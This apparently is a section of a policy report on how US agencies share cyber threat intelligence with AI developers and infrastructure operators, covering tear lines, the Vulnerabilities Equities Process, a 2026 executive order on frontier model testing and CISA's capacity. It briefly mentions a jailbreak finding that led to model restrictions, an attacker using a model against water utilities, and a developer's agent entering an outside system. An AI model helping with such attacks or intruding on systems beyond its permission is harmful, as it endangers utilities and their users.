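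The agency that produced classified information can also control further sharing. Under the 2009 order, an agency that receives a classified document may normally share it with other cleared Americans who need it, unless the originating agency has marked it as requiring prior approval. If the NSA puts that marking on a report, CISA needs the NSA's approval before it forwards the report or copies a sentence from it into an alert.

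Agencies usually get around these limits with a tear line, a part of the report rewritten to give the substance without revealing the source. People with a lower clearance, or none, can read it. For example, the full report might describe a conversation between two named hackers, while the tear line contains instructions for utilities to disconnect a certain pump controller from the internet.

### Why agencies protect their sources

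In 1927 British ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to ciphers that British codebreakers could not read, and Britain lost much of its best intelligence on the Soviet Union for years.

Warning a waterworks about a planned attack could reveal how an agency learned of it. If only four people knew about the attack and they learn of a warning that gives its date, they can infer that someone is listening to one of them. If they then change phones, the agency could hear nothing about their next ten targets. If the source is a person, that person might be killed. If an ally supplied the information, the ally may share less in future, including about terrorism or war.

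A warning is also hard to keep secret. An alert to every American water system is practically public, and intruders already inside a utility's network may be reading its email. An official who wants to help one utility may not know what else the intelligence source provides, which is a good reason to let the originating agency decide whether to share the information.

These arguments are very strong for the text of an intercept, fairly strong for the date of an attack or the identity of the group, and weaker for the name of a vulnerable product, which many people could have discovered independently. Officials' incentives also favor withholding information. They may be punished for exposing a source, but they will probably never hear about a useful warning they withheld, because the utility does not know what it missed.

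### An intercept about water utilities

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which members of a foreign group discuss using an American developer's model to attack water utilities. The message names three utilities, a make of pump controller, and an account the group uses on the developer's service.

1. **The NSA writes a report.** Analysts translate the message and check whether it could be a boast or a deception. The NSA's privacy rules normally require them to replace the names of American companies with descriptions such as "a US technology company", unless readers need the names to understand the intelligence. Here they do, but if the analysts leave the names out, CISA or the FBI has to ask for them.
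2. **Cleared officials at CISA and the FBI read it.** The report is Top Secret and the NSA has kept control over its release, so they cannot yet call anyone outside government.
3. **The NSA approves a tear line.** The people who manage the source consider whether the group could trace each detail back to it. The account name is especially risky if few members of the group know it. If an ally collected the message, the ally has to agree too.
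4. **The FBI briefs the developer.** The NSA's AI security unit also has a reason to be involved, because it sits within the agency's centre for working with industry and promises "intel-driven" collaboration, according to the NSA. Suppose the developer's security chief has the right clearance. With the NSA's approval, an agent can tell her the account name in a secure room. But she cannot type it into the developer's ordinary search tools or give it to an uncleared engineer. She needs an unclassified lead, such as a suggestion to look for accounts asking about that make of controller.
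5. **The developer searches its logs.** Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so what the developer finds in its own records is not classified. It can warn the utilities itself, subject to the same privacy law and contracts as any other warning.
6. **CISA calls the utilities.** It gives them the tear line and sends a version without their names to WaterISAC.

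| Detail | Cleared security chief at the developer | Uncleared engineer at the developer | Uncleared manager at a targeted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the intercept | Probably not, since she can act without it | No | No |
| Account name | Yes, if the NSA approves | Only if the NSA declassifies it | No, and the manager has no use for it |
| Make of controller | Yes | Yes, from the tear line | Yes, from the tear line |
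| The utility is a target | Yes, if she needs it to search the logs | Only if the tear line includes it | Yes, from the tear line |
| Identity of the group | Perhaps | Only if the NSA declassifies it | Only if the NSA declassifies it |

Agencies do not routinely publish how long such approvals take, so most of the times below are assumptions.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Translate, check and write up the intercept | 12 hours | Assumption |
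| Approve the tear line and the developer's lead | 24 hours | Assumption |
| Search the developer's logs | 6 hours | Assumption |
| Reach the right person at each utility | 12 hours | Assumption |
| Clear a utility manager for Top Secret | About eight months | Government average for the fastest 90 per cent of cases in late 2024 |

On these figures, the utilities hear after 48 hours, and approving the tear line takes half of that time. The developer's security chief can learn the account name after about 12 hours but can do little with it until hour 36. If the NSA drafted the tear line alongside the report and approved it in four hours, the utilities would hear after 28 hours. Getting the manager a clearance would not help in an incident that had already started.

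This case is easier than most intelligence warnings because the NSA only has to tell the developer roughly where to look. The developer can then find most of the useful details in its own logs, including any addresses missing from the intercept. The group might still wonder why the developer investigated. A developer that regularly bans accounts for suspected hacking would reveal less, because the group could assume the ban came from routine monitoring.

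Agencies can share information faster in extreme cases. Order 13526 lets the head of an agency, or someone acting for them, disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency, when necessary to respond to "an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland". This exception overrides the originating agency's control over the information. A 2015 intelligence directive also requires agencies to warn the intended victims of killing, serious injury or kidnapping, with some exceptions. That duty would probably apply to a plan to poison the water, but it would not cover a planned ransomware attack on the billing system.

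### The 2015 Act and the record of clearances

The 2015 Act requires agencies to have procedures for sharing threat information in classified and unclassified form, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies must share classified indicators with cleared people outside government, and must share more widely any indicators that can be declassified. The Act calls for "timely" sharing but sets no deadline, and it requires the procedures to protect sources and methods. It therefore supports an official who wants to release a warning but does not force a reluctant agency to release one.

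According to the Congressional Research Service, an indicator can be unclassified even if an agency obtained it through a classified operation. For example, CISA can put an attacker's network address into Automated Indicator Sharing without explaining where it came from, although a utility then has to act on it with very little context.

DHS also sponsors clearances for selected employees of infrastructure companies. In a 2010 GAO survey, 98 per cent of private-sector respondents expected timely and usable threat information from federal partners, but only 27 per cent said they were getting it to a great or moderate extent. The survey is old and was not limited to classified information. Later DHS inspector general reviews found that the department was properly accounting for private-sector clearances, but this does not establish whether clearance holders received useful information.

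The government has also tried giving classified indicators to a few cleared internet companies, which use them to filter traffic for customers without clearance. The DHS inspector general found that only 40 infrastructure organisations were taking part in this programme, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, by May 2014, and blamed limited outreach and resources. The design would still suit AI developers, because a cleared team with its own secure search system could check accounts against a classified list and protect thousands of utilities without showing them the list. Such teams may become more common, since a June 2026 memo called for closer partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

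Officials can also give outsiders temporary access. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and briefed them by secure video, in more than 40 field offices, on who was behind a long series of attacks on banks' websites. The briefings came months after the attacks began in September 2012, but they showed that officials can brief many outsiders without fully investigating each one. Big banks have security departments that can use a briefing about a foreign group, but the manager of a small waterworks mainly needs to know which equipment to disconnect.

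### Declassification before the invasion of Ukraine

From late 2021, the Biden administration repeatedly declassified and released intelligence about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. In December, officials described Russian preparations for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In early February 2022, they accused Russia of planning to fake a video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman offered none beyond the declassified statement.

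Agencies also released information about cyberattacks quickly. On 18 February, three days after floods of traffic hit Ukrainian banks and the defence ministry, the White House publicly blamed Russian military intelligence and said it had technical information linking the agency's infrastructure to the attack. Such attributions often take months. In March the White House said agencies had met more than 100 companies to share new information about possible Russian cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

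The releases did not prevent the invasion, but they made Russia's claims about Ukrainian aggression harder to believe and helped prepare allies to respond. They also showed that declassification can take only days when senior officials make it a priority. Water utilities are less likely to get information that quickly, because a president will not follow every intrusion. The campaign concerned one country and one impending war, and leaders accepted some risk to sources for a very large benefit. Most cyber warnings offer a much smaller benefit, which an official well below the president has to weigh against the risk.

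The Ukraine releases were also meant for the public and foreign governments, who needed conclusions. A security team needs technical details such as addresses and product names, which can reveal more about how an agency gathers intelligence. A fast process for AI incidents would therefore need officials with authority to release these details, and rules they had agreed in advance with the people who manage the sources.

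### Flaws the government keeps

The government also knows about software flaws that nobody else has reported. It can tell the software's maker, who can fix the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is how it decides. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw the public does not know about submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
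2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to agree or object.
3. Agencies that disagree have seven business days to reach a consensus. If they fail, a board of officials from defence, intelligence and civilian departments decides, by vote if necessary.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. It reviews the flaws it keeps every year.

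A disputed flaw could therefore take 20 business days, plus the time the board needs, to reach the product's maker. Under the charter, officials must consider how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. Using a flaw for intelligence can also help defenders, because the NSA might have relied on a secret flaw to get the intercept about the water utilities.

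The best-known failure is the NSA's handling of EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the agency reportedly used for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but in May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue against unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals. By contrast, in January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack.

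#### What a surge of AI-found flaws changes

The VEP seems to have handled a modest number of flaws. In its first public figures, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, but did not say how many the government kept secret. AI models reportedly found only single- or double-digit numbers of flaws through most of 2025, according to the think tank IAPS's review *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, but one model released in February 2026 found more than 500, and Mythos found thousands of high or critical severity. Public disclosures from all sources reached 10,740 in August 2026, about double January's total (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

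Nobody outside government knows how many AI-found flaws now enter the VEP. If agencies found 1,000 a month and disagreed about one in ten, the board would need about 33 hours a month to spend 20 minutes on each disputed flaw, and its members have other jobs. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming surge in flaws requires changes to the process. Daniel, of the Cyber Threat Alliance, helped to run the VEP as Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

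AI also weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret. Secrecy is useful only while nobody else finds the flaw, and a criminal with a similar model can run much the same search. Because openly available models are less than a year behind the leading ones, attackers could find a flaw before its first annual review. Reviewing flaws discovered by a model every month or two would be safer.

Disclosing everything at once would add to the load on maintainers, who are already struggling with the flaws that Anthropic sent them. A patch also shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. Greig reports that Google's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation during 2026 to the rapid use of high-risk exploits rather than a flood of previously unknown flaws. They thought attackers might be using AI to compare versions of a program and work out what a patch had fixed. Disclosure therefore helps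 a bank that updates its software overnight, but it may put a waterworks that can stop its pumps only twice a year in more danger until it can install the patch.

The government could disclose AI-found flaws by default, starting with those in equipment that infrastructure operators depend on, and require an agency to make a specific case for each flaw it wants to keep secret. The board would then have far fewer decisions to make. This approach would also require money for maintainers, because volunteers could not fix all the flaws the NSA would report to them.

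### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

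The order also creates a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government jointly choose which partners get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

A separate provision sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others, to find and validate software flaws and coordinate patches. The order does not mention the VEP. A company considering reporting a flaw to the clearinghouse might reasonably ask whether the NSA could keep it for spying. A public promise that the government will not exploit flaws submitted for repair would help address that concern.

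Later in June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Officials and the company negotiated privately for 18 days. The letter, from a group of senators, notes that the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Nothing public shows that the finding was classified. But defenders who used the models lost them without knowing why, and other developers had no public description of a jailbreak that might have worked on their own models.

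#### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. The order classifies the testing process and does not require the administration to publish the framework (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Press reports suggest that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with a briefing told Fortune (2026) that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined.

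The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It argues that the executive branch is deciding who gets access to powerful technology without oversight from Congress or the public. Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

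On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 remaining records it had found, which total 60 pages. It did so despite an agreement with the group in September, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

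| Records | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework, dated 31 July | National security, the 2015 Act, and internal deliberations or legal advice |
| A seven-page draft executive order, dated 24 May | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | National security, the 2015 Act and confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the Department of Justice's guide stresses that information officials could have classified but did not is not exempt. The government's position therefore implies that at least part of the framework is classified. If so, a small developer without cleared staff may be unable to read the rules it is invited to follow unless officials give it an unclassified version.

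The use of the 2015 Act is surprising because the index describes the names of trusted partners as derived from confidential customer lists, and these are hard to fit into the Act's definition of an indicator or a defensive measure. The business-information exemption seems to fit better and may be enough for the government to win on those records.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims. In September 2025, a judge in another case rejected some claims by the intelligence director's office because the office had used "identical boilerplate language" without explaining the specific harm, according to a Department of Justice summary (2025). That ruling does not decide this case, but it shows that the government has to do more than mention national security.

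Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of companies with early access to a dangerous model would help anyone hoping to steal it. Critics accept that some secrecy is necessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) allows for withholding parts of the framework but calls for its standards, requirements and structure to be public. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The administration could publish who runs the review, how to enter it and what happens to the results without naming any partners.

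### Can classified test results reach defenders?

Under the order, agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which does not mention hospitals, utilities or banks. Another provision directs CISA to help such operators get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But a rural hospital with no security staff would benefit more from a plain list of what to fix than from a model that can hack its equipment.

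CISA is the obvious link because it helps design the testing process and advises on which models are covered. It should therefore see results that it could not have produced in April, when it reportedly had no access to Mythos. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, said that how CISA turns early access into practical guidance for operators would be "a central oversight question" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

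Suppose a government test shows that a new model can take over a common pump controller without human help. The exact test should stay secret, because a developer could train its model to pass and an attacker could copy the method. The government should tell the controller's manufacturer about the flaw. Operators need only a tear line, which might read: "Within a month, attackers may be able to take over this type of controller automatically. Disconnect it from the internet." This warning would not reveal how the government tests models, although it might hint that a developer is about to release a new one.

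An early warning is more useful to operators than a detailed one. Once a model is on sale, attackers can test it themselves, so keeping the test result secret protects much less. The warning is most useful during the 30 days or so when only the government and a few partners have the model. If officials take three weeks to approve a tear line, operators have little more than a week to use it. The NSA could avoid this delay by agreeing on standard wording with CISA for each type of equipment before testing starts, then filling in the result.

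Public test reports used to be another source of information about AI capabilities, but they may have stopped. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's model testers, apparently CAISI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The reports weren't written for infrastructure operators, but ISAC analysts could read them without a clearance and explain them to their members. With fewer public results, ISACs depend more on what developers choose to publish and on whether government officials write tear lines.

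## Agency mandates, capacity and trust

Even if Congress removed every legal obstacle to sharing, a developer with an urgent warning would still need to know which agency to call, and that agency would need enough staff to check the warning and pass it on. The developer would also have to believe that calling would not lead to a penalty.

### Whom to call

The United States has reasonably clear rules about which agency responds to ordinary hacking. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Barack Obama issued in 2016, put the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker and the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, in charge of helping the victim. The first agency to hear of an incident must quickly tell the others. A company that calls the FBI may still want to write to CISA to keep its protection from lawsuits under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

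The directive covers events that endanger computers and networks, as well as exploitable flaws. It does not settle who leads when a model has become dangerously good at hacking but nobody has misused it yet. Other bodies have taken on parts of that problem. CAISI has become the administration's main tester of frontier models, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" under the June 2026 executive order.

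NIST still lists the division of responsibilities as future work, so the table infers it from each agency's mandate.

| Incident | First call in government | Who else needs to know | Gap or overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a model | CISA, and the FBI if lives are at risk | NSA, if a foreign state may be involved | The FBI and CISA may both contact the same victim |
| A developer's own agent enters an American system | CISA, after the victim | CAISI for the model's behaviour, the FBI if it may be a crime | The FBI could treat the caller as a suspect |
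| Someone steals or tampers with a model | FBI | CISA, NSA and CAISI | No agency clearly has the job of warning businesses that depend on the model |
| A model turns out to have a dangerous capability | CAISI | NSA and CISA | CAISI may know first, but CISA has the contacts with operators |

The table omits the national cyber director, a White House official who coordinates policy between agencies, because that office is poorly suited to receiving urgent warnings overnight. It also omits foreign victims. None of the listed agencies has a clear duty to tell a body like Services Australia that an American company's AI agent has accessed its server.

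Outside testers may also be unable to share their findings freely. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation, can publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but Johnson reports that nondisclosure agreements restrict what its researchers say about the rest. A tester who knows something useful to a defender may therefore have to ask the developer before telling anyone.

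AI developers have too many places to report software flaws: the software's maker, CISA, and GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the June order created. The White House (2026) announced in July that GOLD EAGLE had begun taking in and ranking flaws, with the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon involved. Before the order, CISA had the central role in identifying and warning about exploitable flaws, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. A shared clearinghouse could reduce duplication, but only if companies know that it replaces the older reporting routes.

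Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that any attempt to name a formal federal lead for AI security would start a fight among agencies over authority. The Commerce and Treasury departments already have prominent roles that they might not want to give up.

### The task force and CISA's absence

On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

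Clayton also leads discussions on domestic technology policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). In November he took on a third job, running the national cyber director's office until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). One official with all three posts could settle disputes between agencies quickly and press the intelligence agencies to approve tear lines. But he will have little time for any single incident, and neither the task force nor the cyber director's office is an emergency desk.

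The White House left CISA out of its public discussions of the task force, and experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. There does not appear to be a public explanation. One possible reason is Trump's dislike of the agency. A source familiar with his thinking told Axios that he associates CISA with Chris Krebs, the director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Another is that CISA had no permanent director to represent it. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, only in November.

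CISA may also be helping the task force without public mention. It co-wrote the October guidance on control incidents and has a role in GOLD EAGLE, and the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the administration's work as coordinated. But a developer deciding whom to call can only go by the public list.

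### CISA's staff and money

The official figures are in Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Federal fiscal years end on 30 September.

| | Staff in post | Funded positions |
|---|---|---|
| End of fiscal year 2024 | 3,395 | 3,732 |
| End of fiscal year 2025 | 3,178 | 3,732 |
| End of March 2026 | 2,285 | not yet available |
| Request for fiscal year 2027 | – | 2,865 |

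CISA lost 33 per cent of its staff in 18 months, with most of the departures in the last six. Over the same period, the total civilian workforce of its parent department hardly changed. A counting error is unlikely to explain a loss this large, and Axios reported a similar one, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the government switched to a new system for counting staff in 2025 and that some observers worry about inconsistencies.

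Trump requested $2.49 billion for CISA in 2027, which is $386 million, or 13.4 per cent, below the 2025 level. Other reports put the cut at $361 million or $707 million, and CyberScoop suggests the budget documents may use different starting points. For 2026, a January spending agreement in Congress gave CISA $2.6 billion, about $200 million more than Trump had requested, including $20 million to fill critical posts, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

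The 2027 request would pay for 580 more people than CISA employed in March, so the agency could grow even under a budget that cuts its positions. It was preparing to hire hundreds of people by June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026). New staff will take time to learn the work, and longer to build relationships with people such as utility security chiefs.

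The specific cuts in the budget request are more worrying than the total. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA would lose 71 field advisers who help local governments and utilities, and it would run about 240 fewer penetration tests, a cut of around 60 per cent. In these tests, CISA's staff try to break into an operator's network to find its weak points. Spending on the system that combines threat data from across the agency would fall by 55 per cent, and the international affairs team would close. The request would also add 53 state coordinators, who could do some of the advisers' work, though 50 of them would be junior.

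The administration argues that CISA had strayed from its mission. Its earlier budget request described the agency as "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, told senators that she wanted it "back on mission", according to The Record. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Touts Readiness Despite Iran Threat, Funding Cuts* (2025) reported that CISA maintained in June 2025 that it was still delivering "timely, actionable" intelligence. The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA* reports that Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, has since promised to revitalise the agency.

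Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts, so its earlier size may not have been right. But the complaint about censorship explains little of the shrinkage, since the election security programme that the 2027 request would abolish has only 14 people.

An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder to know who at CISA to share threat intelligence with, and that the remaining employees seemed less free to work with companies. CISA had also not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. The source was anonymous, but Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance made a similar criticism on the record, saying CISA lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers on AI threats.

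### How more warnings can slow the response

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws that its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Even that percentage overstates how well users are protected, because Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once maintainers release a patch, whether or not users have installed it.

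Some of the 4,866 may not be dangerous, or even real. In an earlier check, VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate findings in the ledger than fixed ones, and so doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4 per cent of its findings were genuine. VulnCheck also cited Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program. He received five findings from Mythos, and only one was a vulnerability. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had already called the low number of fixes "fishy" in June (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

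A low fix rate could therefore mean that maintainers are overwhelmed by real flaws or that they are spending the same hours rejecting false ones. Suppose a volunteer team can examine 20 reports a week and normally gets 15, but an AI scanner raises that to 50. The backlog then grows by 30 a week and reaches 300 after ten weeks. If the team takes reports in order, one that arrives in the eleventh week waits about 15 weeks, even if attackers are already using the flaw it describes. If the sender had checked its findings and sent only the five most serious each week, the team would have had 20 reports a week to examine and no backlog.

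Urgent reports can be handled first, but someone has to read every report to find out which are urgent. The AI developer sending the reports should do that work, because it knows how it found the flaws and has far more money and computing power than the maintainers. It could test each finding, remove duplicates and attach a working patch before contacting anyone.

Companies with large security teams are coping better. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, according to Anthropic, and Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly fixes, according to The Next Web. Both employ staff to fix flaws in their own products. Whether sharing helps therefore probably depends more on the receiver's capacity than on the number of reports.

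If the law encouraged every developer to send CISA each failed break-in and suspicious account, the agency would have more to sort through with two-thirds of its former staff. GOLD EAGLE is meant to deliver ranked, usable warnings and cut duplicate scanning, which is the right aim. But the White House says GOLD EAGLE works within existing federal authorities and resources, so its sorting may compete with other work for the same people.

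#### What a small utility can act on

A water utility may have one person who looks after the computers along with everything else. If she receives 12 alerts a week and needs 45 minutes to decide whether each one applies, she will spend nine hours a week reading them before she fixes anything, and she will soon stop opening them.

Operators of industrial equipment can act on a message that includes the name of the affected product, a way to check whether they have it, and one instruction with a deadline. They have little use for the name of the AI model, the prompt that got past its safeguards or a theory about which government is responsible. The instruction also has to suit their equipment. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that patching devices that run physical machinery is harder than updating ordinary software (*Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's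 response to Mythos*). An instruction such as "Disconnect the controller from the internet by Friday and call this number if you can't" may be more useful than a link to a patch.

Sending her only the alerts that apply to her equipment would help even more. Her ISAC or a CISA adviser could keep a list of that equipment and check each warning against it. Attackers would find such a list useful, so whoever holds it must protect it well. Someone would also have to visit thousands of small operators to draw up the lists, which is close to what the field advisers covered by the 2027 cuts already do.

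Several proposals would put more money into defence. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) suggests $500 million in matching credits for using frontier models to find and reduce vulnerabilities. Larger operators could use the credits, but a town that cannot pay its share would get nothing, and finding flaws is of little help to a utility with nobody to fix them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses more on repair. It recommends that Congress fund local utilities and small businesses directly and supply technical experts along with the money.

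### Confiding in an agency that can punish

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew nearly hit a mountain on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after misunderstanding an instruction. The airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn others. Six weeks later a TWA flight made the same mistake, and all 92 people aboard died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a system for reporting near-misses, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the system to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names before it passes on the lessons, and a pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

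AI developers have no equivalent. CAISI, which asks them to discuss their models' dangers voluntarily, is part of the Commerce Department, as is the bureau that enforces export controls. Export controls were the authority used in the June 2026 action that took two of Anthropic's models offline.

Officials did not disclose their security concern at the time. It was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. There is a reasonable case for acting first and explaining later. If a jailbreak gave foreign users serious help with hacking, every day of delay could have produced more victims, and a full public explanation might have taught others the trick. The government also restored access once the negotiations ended. However, it has not explained why it needed to restrict both models entirely to deal with a narrow flaw.

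No public evidence shows that Anthropic volunteered the finding or that CAISI passed on something it was told in confidence, but the effect on candour does not depend on either. Other developers now know that Commerce can respond to a jailbreak by taking a product off the market for nearly three weeks. A developer's safety team may still want to report a jailbreak at once, but its executives have a reason to fix it quietly first. The 2015 Act offers limited protection, because an unused jailbreak may not count as an indicator and the Act's limits on enforcement may not cover an export restriction on future access.

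The task force has a similar weakness. Developers that brief it are sharing information with Ferguson, whose commission enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, and Michael, whose department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

#### The wider dispute with Anthropic

That declaration arose from a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Pete Hegseth ordered the designation, and Trump posted that every federal agency should stop using the company's products. A judge later ruled these actions "arbitrary and capricious", according to Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*.

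The government had a legitimate interest in deciding how its armed forces could use software they bought, but it could have protected that interest by choosing another supplier. The wider ban also affected civilian officials who had no part in the dispute but needed to understand Mythos.

Defense One's sources described a "general prohibition" on further engagement with Anthropic and near-total silence from the national cyber director's office. Some agencies' technology chiefs turned to private companies for advice on protecting their networks. Several people declined to discuss Mythos with Axios because of the litigation. In June, two months after Mythos was announced, the White House was still considering whether CISA should use it to scan federal networks (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*).

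Anthropic kept sharing information despite the dispute. It briefed CISA and NIST in April and held sessions for federal technology chiefs in early May, and the NSA used the model throughout. One of Defense One's sources said the cyber director's office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. The dispute did the clearest damage within government, where officials were unsure whether they were allowed to listen. A less prominent developer, without Anthropic's lawyers or its public commitment to safety, might have decided that talking to the government was not worth the trouble.

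Separating the people who receive confidential reports from the people who impose penalties would help, as it did in aviation. CISA could receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation, because it has little power to punish AI developers. CAISI could also do this if the Commerce Department promised in writing not to use voluntary reports as grounds for export restrictions, except in an emergency it defined in advance. Companies would need to see the department keep that promise at least once before they relied on it.

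### Institutions or statutes first?

CSIS argues for building more institutions. It wants CISA to design a breach-tracking system and then hand the routine work to a new federally funded research centre, which could keep its experts when administrations change. Considerable evidence supports prioritising institutions over new laws. Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing collapsed while every protection in the 2015 Act was in force. OpenAI's warning reached Services Australia and then moved slowly through the Australian government. Nothing public suggests that a statute prevented CISA from getting access to Mythos, and GOLD EAGLE started within weeks without a new law.

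Some evidence also supports the view that legal certainty comes first. The oil and gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings after DHS abolished the council that had protected their meetings from disclosure rules. Chris Meserole testified that antitrust worries kept frontier developers from discussing countermeasures to distillation. Hiring more analysts at CISA would not authorise a developer to disclose a conversation that the Stored Communications Act protects. Hayden's account of critical infrastructure status also supports this view, because that status is a legal designation that brings practical help, including free incident response and real-time threat intelligence.

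Public cases will make government agencies look like the main barrier to sharing information more often than they are. An agency that mishandles a warning leaves emails and witnesses behind, but if a company's lawyer stops a warning from being sent, usually nobody outside the company learns that it existed.

While the 2015 Act remains in force, institutions seem to limit warnings to defenders more than the law does. The Act already covers the addresses, flaws and methods that a hospital or waterworks most needs, but someone at CISA or an ISAC must still have time to handle the warnings. The law is the greater limit on exchanges between rival developers and on sharing customers' conversations. If the Act expires on 11 December, the law will also matter more for warnings to defenders.

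The order of reforms also matters. A wider safe harbour would bring in more reports, which CISA would have to sort with about 1,100 fewer people than it had in 2024. Without a new statute, and before Congress next votes, the agencies could set up a contact list, appoint a duty officer who understands AI models and commit in writing to how officials will use the information they receive.

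## Mandatory incident reporting

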